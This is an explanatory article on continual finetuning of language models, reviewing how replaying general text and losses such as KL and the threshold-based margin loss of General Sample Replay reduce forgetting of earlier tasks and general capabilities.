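# Replaying general text to protect earlier tasks in continual finetuning of language models

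## What does it mean to protect earlier tasks with general text?

Continual finetuning trains one language model on a sequence of tasks, where the data for each task is no longer available once the next task begins. Suppose a company starts with a model already trained on a large part of the web. It finetunes the model to grade restaurant reviews from very negative to very positive, then to sort encyclopedia entries by topic (company, athlete, plant and so on), and then to do natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the end, the model is good at inference but has usually become worse at the review and topic tasks, and at things it could do before finetuning, such as answering exam questions.

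Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GeRe*, measured both losses on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, over fifteen tasks that include these three kinds in a different order. Without protection, accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 65.7% just after training on them to 12.3% at the end. Topic labelling fell from 99.1% to 83.8%, and inference from 85.2% to 0.5%. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across 57 subjects, fell from 66.5% to 38.3%, where guessing gives 25%.

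Forgetting here means the drop in a task's accuracy after the model has learned it. Accuracy can drop even when the knowledge is still stored but the model no longer brings it out, which researchers call spurious forgetting. An inference score of 0.5% is far below the roughly 33% that guessing among three labels would give, so the model has probably stopped answering with those labels. Earlier in the same run, inference accuracy fell to zero after one task and recovered to 52.6% after the next, though the model saw no more examples from that dataset.

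The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing other data into the training for each new task. Task replay uses a stored sample of data from the earlier tasks. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this sample as a memory buffer that the model trains on together with the current task. The developer has to store the buffer, add to it with every task and have the right to keep the data. General replay instead uses general-domain text unrelated to any of the finetuned tasks. General Sample Replay, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, reuses the same thousand texts for every new task, including an advertisement for offices in Birmingham and a snake breeder's note on a rare colour pattern. It is not obvious that such text can replace stored reviews from an earlier task.

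How much a model forgets also depends on which of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, change during training. Full-parameter finetuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, replacing a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are both very thin. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and an inner width of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Zhang and colleagues trained 0.042% of the weights this way, and without any replay the model ended at 55.8% on MMLU, compared with 38.3% after full-parameter finetuning. LoRA can still cause forgetting, however, because the added matrices change the model's output. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, finetuned a much smaller model (205 million weights) on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned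 less and forgot more than full-parameter finetuning.

### Average performance and forgetting

A common headline number in this field is average performance (AP), the final model's mean accuracy over all tasks in the sequence. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy on task j just after training on task i. With T tasks,

AP = [a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T

Average forgetting compares each task's accuracy when the model had just learned it with its accuracy at the end. The last task has had no time to fade, so the average runs over the other T − 1:

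F = {[a(1, 1) − a(T, 1)] + … + [a(T−1, T−1) − a(T, T−1)]} / (T − 1)

The accuracies below are invented, for the company's sequence of reviews, topics and inference.

| Run | Just trained on | Reviews | Topics | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | Reviews | 80 | | |
| No replay | Topics | 70 | 90 | |
| No replay | Inference | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| General replay | Reviews | 86 | | |
| General replay | Topics | 75 | 95 | |
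| General replay | Inference | 65 | 84 | 79 |

Without replay, AP is (60 + 80 + 70) / 3 = 70. The model loses 20 points on reviews and 10 on topics, so F is 15. With general replay, AP is (65 + 84 + 79) / 3 = 76, but the model loses 21 points on reviews and 11 on topics, so F is 16, slightly worse than before. The whole six-point gain in AP came from learning each task better in the first place, so a higher AP alone doesn't show that the general text protected the earlier tasks.

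If L is the mean accuracy on each task right after the model learns it, then AP = L − F × (T − 1)/T. In the example, L rises from 80 to 86.7, which outweighs the extra point of forgetting. In Zhang and colleagues' run without replay, the task-by-task accuracies give an L of 83.5% and an AP of 37.5%, so F is about 49 points. Multi-task training, the upper bound, trains on all the tasks at once and reached 81.0%. One model of this size can therefore hold all fifteen tasks, and the low AP comes from learning them in sequence.

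There is good reason to expect the pattern in the invented table. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, mixed generic text into training on a single new domain and measured only that domain. With their 150-million-weight models, ordinary finetuning would have needed up to 1.87 times as much domain data to reach the same loss. With 8-billion-weight Llama models, mixing improved web navigation by up to 4.5% (where the generic data was instruction-following conversation) and question answering in Basque by up to 2%. They suggest that generic data slightly steadies the first steps of finetuning and makes the model less prone to overfit a small sample. These gains would raise AP even though they don't come from protection against forgetting.

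Other authors have tried to separate the two effects. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) separately reports the loss on each task right after training on it and the loss on all tasks at the end. In their survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that a high AP can mask uneven results across tasks. Their forgetting rate measures the drop from a task's best accuracy before the end, rather than from its accuracy just after it was learned, so it is larger than F whenever a later task improved accuracy on an earlier one.

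A model may lose correct answers on a task even if its accuracy there stays the same. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions and compared its answers on four other tasks, item by item, before and after training. On average, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. For this reason, they also report retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct.

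### Four choices inside general replay

Two papers can both report a result for general replay and have done quite different things. Most versions fit one formula,

total loss = loss on the current task + λ × loss on the replayed text,

where λ sets the strength of the replay. The formula leaves open which text to use, what the model must match on it, which model supplies the target, and when the text goes in.

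The text does not have to come from the model's own pretraining data, which most developers of open models do not publish. Marek and colleagues also use text from another model's training data and text that the model generates itself. Some methods replay a fixed set, like the thousand texts in General Sample Replay. Kotha and Liang instead draw new samples in their experiments, because web text is abundant.

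The simplest target for the model to match is the text itself. Next-token loss, the ordinary language-model objective, is −log p(actual next token), so it penalises giving the actual next token a low probability. KL loss instead penalises departures from the predictions of a frozen reference model. If the reference model gives each possible next token v probability q(v) and the trained model gives it p(v), the loss is the sum over v of q(v) × log[q(v)/p(v)]. Hidden-state matching penalises differences between the two models' internal activations on the same text. Zhang and colleagues introduce a looser form, threshold-based margin loss (TM loss), which only keeps each activation in its original range.

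The choice of loss can determine whether replay helps or hurts. Marek and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing hardware, while replaying substitute text. With KL loss, the model kept almost all of its accuracy on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. With next-token loss on the same text, it forgot more than it did without replay. They think this may be because next-token loss trains the model to learn a whole new distribution of text, whereas KL loss only penalizes changes in its predictions. When the reference model generated the text, the two losses have the same gradient on average and differ mostly in noise.

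Next-token loss on human-written text uses no reference model. KL loss and hidden-state matching do, and their effect depends heavily on when that model was frozen. The base model, from before any finetuning, never learned to grade reviews on the company's scale, so its outputs on web pages contain nothing about that task. A copy frozen just before the new task has learned the earlier tasks, and its outputs may contain traces of them, which is the idea behind pseudorehearsal. In a toy experiment with four tasks on short strings of digits, Marek and colleagues froze such a copy before each new task and sampled replay text from it. The samples looked exactly like the old training examples, and forgetting disappeared, but this method is much closer to task replay than to replaying web pages.

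The last choice is whether to mix in general text while the model learns the task to be protected, while it learns later tasks, or both. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, had a model memorise random pairs of character strings and then trained it on other facts. Without mixing, its accuracy on the pairs fell from 100% to 13.5% on average. Accuracy was 27.8% when generic text was mixed in only during the later training, and 8.4% when it was mixed in only during memorisation, which is worse than no mixing. A method that adds text to every task in a long sequence mixes it in at both stages, and AP combines the two effects.

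### The weak claim and the strong claim

Rehearsal of stored samples is the older practice, and it came into instruction training with little change. *Beyond Static Models* credits Scialom and colleagues with the first such study, which kept a fixed proportion of earlier data in the mix. The use of pretraining text developed separately. *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in the Pretrain-Finetuning of Dialogue Response Models* (2019) mixed a random subset of the pretraining data into every pass over a dialogue dataset, typically starting with four times as much pretraining data as dialogue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's InstructGPT made the model worse on several public benchmarks, and that adding updates on pretraining text greatly reduced the damage. *OPT-IML*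 (2022) tried several shares of pretraining data in instruction training and settled on 5%. Performance on held-out tasks improved as the share rose to 10%, then declined. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls mixing general data into later training the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Work on mixing in pretraining text has mainly tried to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, and rarely a task from earlier in a finetuning sequence.

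So the history mostly concerns a weak claim, that replaying general text preserves a model's general abilities through finetuning. Zhang and colleagues explicitly make the strong claim, that general text is also enough to protect the earlier tasks, with no stored samples of them. They argue that a small fixed set of general samples preserves general abilities, and that preserving these abilities improves performance across the whole sequence of tasks, so replaying samples of old tasks is unnecessary. They reason that a model with better general abilities overfits each task less, so the tasks conflict less.

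That may be right, but evidence for the weak claim does not support the strong one. Restoring the base model after every task would preserve its general abilities perfectly but lose every task it had learned. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their LoRA experiments when they raised the weight on the TM loss from 1 to 100. The MMLU score rose from 65.3% to 65.9%, close to the base model's 66.5%, but AP over the fifteen tasks fell from 75.1% to 63.9%, well below the 73.4% reached without replay. We can't tell from these averages whether the heavier penalty kept the model from learning the tasks or made it lose them afterwards.

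## Does replaying general text keep general capabilities?

Replay keeps most of a model's general capabilities through one round of finetuning, but only if the replayed text and the loss suit the model. For a model fresh from pretraining, replaying a small share of its own pretraining text is enough. A model that has also gone through instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, still noticeably loses some capabilities when the replayed text is web-like.

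Finetuning without replay can greatly reduce general capabilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 percentage points in general-capability scores, with losses in instruction following and multilingual understanding.

### How much text is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how forgetting depends on the amount of replay. They pretrained five models, with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights, on a web corpus. They then finetuned each model separately on twelve narrower collections, such as scientific preprints, company emails and mathematics problems. The finetuning sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Across 1,500 runs, they drew 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5% of the training text from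 the pretraining corpus instead. They measured forgetting as the rise in next-token loss on pretraining text, at the point in each run where loss on held-out finetuning text was lowest.

One formula fits the results well:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + B × p) × N]^α + E

Both losses are on pretraining text. D is the number of distinct finetuning tokens and N is the number of weights in the model. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each collection. Larger models forget less. More finetuning data causes more forgetting, because the model trains longer before reaching its best point and drifts further from where it started.

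The share p appears only as a multiplier on N, so in this formula replay has the same effect as a larger model. For the mathematics problems, B is 9,135, so at p = 1% the multiplier is 1 + 91 and the model forgets as little as one with 92 times as many weights. For Wikipedia, B is 287 and the multiplier at the same p is only 3.9. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a fraction p of the weights goes to the pretraining task and works B times more efficiently there. This is an interpretation of the formula, and they did not test it inside the models.

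The constant E is about 0.05 in every collection, and replay does not remove it. The researchers attribute it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Pretraining ends with very small updates, and using larger ones in finetuning undoes some of their benefit, even when the model trains only on pretraining text.

The table applies the published constants to the worst case, which is the smallest model with the largest finetuning set. The results leave out E and are approximate because the constants are rounded.

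| Finetuning text | B | Size multiplier at 1% replay | Rise in loss, no replay | Rise in loss, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 9,135 | 92 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| European Parliament debates | 1,849 | 19 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Computer code | 1,512 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Scientific preprints | 544 | 6.4 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Court opinions | 263 | 3.6 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 3.9 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

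After a rise of 1.8, the model typically assigns the correct next token about a sixth of its earlier probability, compared with about nine tenths after a rise of 0.1. Finetuning on the collections least like ordinary web text does the most damage, and replay helps most there. Finetuning on Wikipedia does little damage even without replay.

Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting, but their formula supports a slightly weaker claim. When the smallest model is finetuned on preprints, 1% removes about three quarters of the rise in pretraining loss, and it takes 5% to reduce the rise from 0.62 to about 0.05. The largest model's pretraining loss rises by only about 0.05 on the same preprints without any replay, so with 1% almost no rise remains.

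In absolute terms, 1% is very little text. In one run, the model had seen roughly 600,000 tokens of pretraining text when it reached its best point, after about 1,800 steps. However, none of that text was repeated during finetuning. In a separate test with the smallest model, Bethune and colleagues limited the pool of replay text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A tiny pool was enough when the finetuning set was small and training was short. With a large finetuning set, the model went over the same pool many times, began to overfit it, and got worse on the rest of the pretraining corpus. A model that replays a fixed set of a thousand texts, as in General Sample Replay, might overfit them in the same way over a long sequence of tasks, at least with next-token loss.

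Replay at these levels does almost no harm to performance on the new domain. The share p had so little effect on the finetuning loss that Bethune and colleagues left it out of their formula for that loss. With only 900,000 tokens of company emails, some replay even improved the loss. The 1.87-fold data saving that Kotha and Liang found on the new domain was for instruction following. The saving was 1.49-fold for mathematics and only 1.09-fold for code, which their generic corpus deliberately excludes. Code also tolerated the smallest share of replay. Replay does add computation. If it takes up a share r of the training steps, the run needs 1/(1 − r) times as many steps to cover the same new data, which makes it about 1% longer at 1% replay and twice as long at 50%.

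The formula's average error is 0.49%, and a version fitted only to models of up to 334 million weights predicted the loss of the two larger models to within 0.83%. But these are percentages of the whole loss after finetuning, most of which was there before finetuning began, so the errors are larger as a share of the loss added by forgetting. The formula also covers only models that are small by current standards. A more basic limitation is that loss on web text is an average over every kind of page. A model could lose a skill that is rarely needed to predict web text, such as answering in a requested format, and the average would hardly change.

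### When the pretraining text is not available

Bethune and colleagues could replay the corpus they had pretrained their models on, but developers who start from somebody else's model usually can't replay its pretraining corpus. Marek and colleagues tested replay both with and without access to the original corpus.

In the first experiment, they pretrained the 205-million-weight model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then finetuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They used a strong replay penalty (λ = 10) and a low learning rate. KL loss led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text came from the real corpus or from the base model's output. Next-token loss led to only slightly more forgetting.

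The second was the Verilog experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in which next-token loss on substitute text did more harm than no replay. The finetuning set held about 200,000 Verilog examples, and the substitute text came from the training corpus of OLMo 3, another open model. Marek and colleagues also had Llama generate its own replay text by prompting it with only the marker that opens a document. Despite its instruction tuning, it produced text like its pretraining data, such as a report of a randomized trial, an essay on Cinderella, and the first lines of a Python program. KL loss worked equally well on Llama's own text and on the substitute.

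Next-token loss probably did so much better in the first experiment because the model had already learned to predict the replayed corpus, so the loss mostly pulled the model back towards its earlier behavior. KL loss is safer for anyone who has to guess what the pretraining data looked like.

Only the Verilog experiment used a model with more than a billion weights, and most of the others used models with at most 46 million. Marek and colleagues also measured Llama's forgetting on three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge).

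### Capacity and learning rate

Replay can't stop a model with no spare capacity from forgetting old material as it learns new material. Marek and colleagues finetuned two small models on Spanish, using a KL penalty on self-generated text to preserve the models' existing abilities. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best amount for a fixed computing budget, and it got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it lost some English for every improvement in Spanish. Small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 passes over the data when the penalty was strong, and reached it but forgot a lot when the penalty was weak.

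This could become a practical problem, because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. But adding replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did, across the sizes that Marek and colleagues tested on mathematical text.

In another English-to-Spanish test, Marek and colleagues trained models at different learning rates to the same Spanish loss. Lower rates led to less forgetting, with diminishing returns, but required more steps, eventually ten times as many for a tenth of the learning rate. With replay, they could use a high learning rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that normally occurs at that rate.

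It is unclear how much replay adds once the learning rate is right. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B without replay and tracked nine general capabilities, from coding to refusing harmful requests. They compared two settings on a task that involves choosing software tools. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on that task but kept 9.27 points more of the general capabilities. On chemistry questions, their preferred setting gained 34.6 points in accuracy and lost 1.4 points in general capabilities. The setting with the highest chemistry accuracy gained 2.2 points more but also lost 7.1 points more.

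Bar exam questions were harder. The best compromise gained 23.3 points on the exam but lost 9.9 elsewhere, and when Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. Replay might help here, but they did not try it. A larger model with 14 billion weights showed the same overall pattern, so the choice of settings still mattered with more capacity.

The measured benefit of replay therefore depends on the run it is compared with. If the run without replay used a needlessly high learning rate, that benefit includes damage that a lower learning rate would have avoided.

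### What instruction-tuned models lose

Shi, Kou and Zhou (*InstructReplay*, 2026) looked more closely at which abilities suffer. They took three instruction-tuned models with three to four billion weights (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) and taught them new facts from 9,600 question-and-answer pairs. One set of facts came from energy and engineering documents and the other from recent biomedical articles, giving six combinations of model and domain. Each run started from the original model.

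Ordinary finetuning did severe damage on every benchmark where the model has to write an answer. On average across the six combinations, accuracy fell by

- 44.9 points on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as "use only lowercase letters"
- 36.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems
- 30.5 points on HumanEval+, which asks for working Python functions
- 28.0 points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

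The average of the four is 35 points. On MMLU, the fall was 0.4 points.

Much of the loss seems to come from how the models answer. Answers in the new training data averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the base models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After finetuning, the typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When Shi and colleagues asked SmolLM3 for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the finetuned model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter. Missed word counts explain only a small part of the drop on IFEval. The pass rate fell by 11 points on length requirements and by 55 points on format requirements such as lists and sections. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of responses in which the scoring program could find no valid answer rose from 6% to 45%.

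MMLU scores showed almost none of this because of how Shi and colleagues scored the test. They used a common method in which the model writes nothing, and the scoring program takes the answer option, out of four, to which the model gives the highest probability. A model that no longer explains its reasoning or follows a format can still rank the options correctly. Joshi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different model with different finetuning tasks. Most of the decline was in coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety tests, while scores on MMLU and three similar benchmarks stayed fairly stable.

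So a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that a model has kept its general capabilities, though a large fall, like the one in the fifteen-task run without replay, is still a bad sign. Better measurement needn't take many more tests. Joshi and colleagues chose the same training settings using MMLU, one mathematics benchmark and one test of refusing harmful requests as they did using the full set of nine capabilities, on both of the tasks where they checked.

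### Replaying the model's own answers

Shi and colleagues' remedy, InstructReplay, starts with 9,600 general prompts, split equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. The base model answers each prompt once before finetuning. Each finetuning step then uses equal numbers of new-domain examples and saved answers, with next-token loss on the new examples and KL loss on the saved answers. The KL loss uses the base model as reference and has a weight of λ = 0.25.

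The mean decline over the five benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models also learned the new facts about as well as they did with ordinary finetuning, with their accuracy on test questions rising by 15.5 points rather than 15.2.

Shi and colleagues changed the replayed text and the loss to find out which part of the recipe was responsible. All figures in the table are in percentage points, averaged over the six combinations.

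| Replayed text | Loss on it | Change on IFEval | Mean decline, five benchmarks | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Answers from the new domain | KL | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Unprompted samples from the base model | KL | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions, answers from a dataset | Next-token | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions, base model's own answers | Next-token | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
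| General instructions, base model's own answers | KL | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

IFEval scores fall by about 43 points when the KL penalty is applied to domain answers, 14 with unprompted samples, and 3 with the model's own answers to general instructions. These results differ because the penalty holds the model's predictions in place only at the positions where it is applied. Predictions elsewhere change with the shared weights, and the penalty affects them only indirectly. On domain answers, the penalty opposes the new training at the same positions where that training is meant to change the model. Unprompted samples are outside the chat format, whereas answers to general instructions are the kind of text that users and most benchmarks ask for.

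The first step in that progression isn't a perfectly fair comparison, because the penalty applied at only about a tenth as many positions with the domain answers. The second is better controlled, because Shi and colleagues matched each unprompted sample in length to a saved answer.

Marek and colleagues also replayed unprompted samples when finetuning Llama, and this appeared to end forgetting almost completely. They tried replay weights of 1, 3 and 10, all well above 0.25, and trained for longer, but the choice of benchmarks may also explain some of the disagreement. In Shi and colleagues' runs with unprompted samples, MMLU fell by only 0.8 points, while IFEval fell by 14.2 and HumanEval+ by 15.9. Marek and colleagues tested Llama on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which could easily have missed a similar loss.

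The source of the replayed answers also matters. With the same prompts and next-token loss, scores fell by a mean of 7.5 points when the model replayed answers from an existing dataset and 3.1 points when it replayed its own. SmolLM3 did especially badly with the dataset's answers. Its MMLU score, which ordinary finetuning had barely changed, dropped from 59.3% to 41.1% in the engineering runs. Shi and colleagues suspected a formatting quirk in those answers, but removing it and retraining did not restore the score.

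de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found the same thing in a model about eight times as large. Finetuning Qwen3-32B on responses written by Claude, Anthropic's model, lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Mixing in general instructions that Qwen had answered itself recovered most of the loss. Answers to the same prompts from Claude Sonnet did not.

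The replayed answers may not have to come from the model being finetuned. In a related test on a small Qwen model, de la Fuente and Conmy varied which model rewrote the finetuning data itself. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lowered GPQA accuracy, but rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the small model's own. They think the harm depends on how close the text is to what the small model would have written.

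The choice of loss hardly matters when the model generated the replayed text itself. The mean decline was 2.4 points with KL loss and 3.1 with next-token loss. This fits the earlier point that the two losses have the same gradient on average when the reference model wrote the text. The benchmarks used only 64 coding problems and 100 mathematics problems, so the gap could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for a combined score, new facts learned minus forgetting. InstructReplay was clearly ahead of unprompted samples in four of the six combinations and clearly ahead of the dataset's answers in two. In none of the six was it clearly ahead of next-token loss on the same answers.

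These results may overstate the size of the effects. All the full-weight runs used one learning rate, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a different one might have reduced the 35-point loss even without replay. The abilities tested also overlap heavily with the kinds of prompt replayed. Nobody has checked whether replay preserves anything the prompts don't cover, such as safety behaviour or the handling of very long documents.

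### What to replay

For a model fresh from pretraining, the best-supported replay data is new text from its own pretraining corpus, trained with ordinary next-token loss. About 1% of the training mix is a sensible start, and 5% is safer for a small model or a domain far from web text. A developer without access to the corpus can sample text from the base model and use KL loss.

The best replay data for an instruction-tuned model is its own answers to a broad set of general instructions, with either next-token or KL loss. Web-like text with KL loss is second best. Web text that the model didn't generate, used with next-token loss, is unreliable and can be worse than no replay.

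It is much less clear how much replay these models need. Shi and colleagues replayed about three million tokens per model, roughly ten times as many as the new domain supplied, and their published comparison varies only the weight λ. On the engineering facts, raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 cut Qwen3-4B's mean decline from 20.3 points to 1.4. A weight of 4 cut it only slightly further, to 1.2, and reduced the new learning by a quarter. The 1% figure comes from next-token loss on web text in models without instruction tuning, and there's no good reason to assume it applies to these models.

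Of these replay results, only Marek and colleagues' toy sequence on strings of digits involves a task that the model learned in an earlier finetuning stage. The other experiments train one model on one new domain and measure the effect on abilities it already had. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use, and a lower learning rate in the second stage was enough to preserve the chemistry without replay. In any test of the strong claim, replay should have to beat that baseline.

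In the replay experiments, instruction following is the ability most like an earlier task, because developers also teach it after pretraining. Training on unprompted samples with KL loss prevented about two thirds of the drop in IFEval score, but the reference model could already follow instructions. Replaying web pages with a base model as the reference would lack that advantage, because the base model has not learned the newly learned task that replay is meant to protect.

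## How does General Sample Replay work?

General Sample Replay, or GeRe for short, replays web pages and uses the base model as the reference. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the upkeep that replay usually involves, such as choosing new samples and a new mixing ratio for every task. A developer who uses GeRe does the preparation once:

1. Take 1,000 general texts.
2. Run the base model over them and store its last-layer hidden states, the internal activations from which it predicts each next token.
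3. Work out a normal range for each dimension of those hidden states.

General Sample Replay then mixes the same 1,000 texts into the training data for every task, including the first. It penalizes any activation that falls outside the range it was in when the base model processed the same text.

### The thousand texts

Zhang and colleagues downloaded the first file of *SlimPajama-6B*, a small public sample of a much larger corpus, and kept its first 1,000 entries without curating them. The larger corpus had already been shuffled, so these entries should be close to a random draw even though they come from the top of a file. By size, about 83% of *SlimPajama-6B* comes from two collections of crawled web pages. The rest is code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer pages.

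The larger corpus is Cerebras' *SlimPajama-627B*, a cleaned version of RedPajama, an open reproduction of the data recipe for the original LLaMA models. Zhang and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, a later model in that family, so their texts probably resemble its pretraining data without being a sample of it. They used the same thousand texts in every experiment, so we can't tell from their results how much depends on which texts were drawn.

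GeRe cuts each of its 1,000 general texts to at most 562 tokens, so the whole set has at most 562,000 tokens. In the full-parameter version, the model makes 15 passes over the data for each of fifteen tasks. If every pass includes all 1,000 texts, the model sees each one 225 times. The model could overfit such a small set, which is a good reason to look for a training target that lets it learn more from each text.

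### From hidden states to thresholds

Llama's 8-billion-weight model produces a last-layer hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token it reads. It multiplies this hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into next-token probabilities (both sizes are from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The hidden state supplies 4,096 target values per token of text, whereas next-token loss has one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a few extreme values tend to dominate the probabilities, while hidden states keep finer detail.

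At two bytes per number, the full set of hidden states takes up at most 4.6 GB, compared with about 144 GB for the vocabulary scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore stored only the hidden states for their comparison with KL loss, and recomputed the scores during training with the base model's output matrix. Neither version needs a second full model in memory.

The next step is to decide how far an activation may move. For each dimension k, GeRe takes the mean m and standard deviation σ of the stored activations, over every token of every text, and sets two thresholds:

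lower threshold τ⁻ = m − σ

upper threshold τ⁺ = m + σ

An activation above τ⁺ counts as positively activated, one below τ⁻ as negatively activated, and anything between them as non-activated. (The paper's formula for the three states has the positive and negative labels the wrong way round, but its definition in words is the one given here.)

If the activations in a dimension follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them are non-activated. Zhang and colleagues see this as matching an idea they take from neuroscience, that a small share of neurons carries the critical information. Normality is plausible but only partly checked. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) shows roughly bell-shaped distributions of hidden states in three middle blocks of Llama-3-8B, but GeRe uses the last layer. The method also works with other distributions, and only the share in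 the middle band would change.

It matters that each dimension has its own thresholds, so that its values are compared with its own usual range. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found twelve last-layer dimensions in Llama-3-8B that take extreme values on most inputs. These dimensions help the model predict very common words, and setting them to zero cut its next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%. If all 4,096 dimensions shared one pair of thresholds, these twelve would count as activated almost all the time, and most changes in them would go undetected.

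### The threshold-based margin loss

Let h be the activation that the base model produced at some token and dimension, and ĥ the activation that the model in training produces there. The TM loss depends on the state of h:

| State of the stored activation h | TM loss |
|---|---|
| Negatively activated (h < τ⁻) | max(ĥ − τ⁻, 0) |
| Non-activated (τ⁻ ≤ h ≤ τ⁺) | max(ĥ − τ⁺, 0) + max(τ⁻ − ĥ, 0) |
| Positively activated (h > τ⁺) | max(τ⁺ − ĥ, 0) |

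In each case, the loss is zero if ĥ is in the same state as h. Otherwise, it is the distance from ĥ to the nearest edge of h's state. GeRe averages this loss over all tokens and dimensions of a text.

In this example, a dimension has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, so the thresholds are −0.3 and 0.7. The table compares the TM loss with two stricter forms of hidden-state matching that Zhang and colleagues also tested. L1 loss is the absolute difference between the two activations, and L2 loss is the squared difference.

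| Base model's activation | Trained model's activation | TM loss | L1 loss | L2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (positive) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 1.1 (positive) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1.1 (positive) | 3.0 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 (non-activated) | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 (non-activated) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| −0.6 (negative) | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the activation has dropped out of the positive state. The TM loss is 0.3, the amount the activation must rise to get back to 0.7. It does not have to return to 1.1. In the second row, the activation has moved but is still positive, so the TM loss is zero.

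The third and fourth rows show how loosely the TM loss constrains activations. A positive activation can grow without limit, and a non-activated one can move anywhere in a band two standard deviations wide, without increasing the loss. Since the next-token scores depend on the exact activations, a model with a TM loss of zero can still make different predictions from the base model. Zhang and colleagues want this slack because they consider exact matching too rigid for a model that also has to learn new tasks.

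A closely related idea appeared earlier in image recognition. In *Knowledge Transfer via Distillation of Activation Boundaries Formed by Hidden Neurons*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Their loss penalised the student only where a neuron was on in one network and off in the other, or where the student's neuron was within a small margin of switching. They argued that squared error concentrates on large activations and barely distinguishes a weak response from none. With 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their student misclassified 21.5% of test images, compared with 37.0% for the best earlier method. So a coarse record of which neurons are active can convey a lot of what the teacher has learned. Neurons in those networks switch on at zero, which gives a natural boundary. The last-layer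 activations of a language model have no such switching point, so GeRe has to take its thresholds from statistics.

The TM loss needs only the state of each stored activation, which fits in two bits. A developer who uses no other form of hidden-state matching could therefore shrink the 4.6 GB to about 0.6 GB.

### Balancing the losses

Zhang and colleagues add the TM loss to plain replay, so the model also trains on the thousand texts with ordinary next-token loss. The total is

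total loss = next-token loss + ω × TM loss.

They tried fixed weights of 1 and 100, and a dynamic weight that changes at every step:

ω = next-token loss / TM loss.

If the next-token loss is 0.5 and the TM loss is 0.01, then ω is 50 and both terms contribute 0.5. Training treats ω as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the TM loss would cancel out of the second term and the model would not be trained to reduce it.

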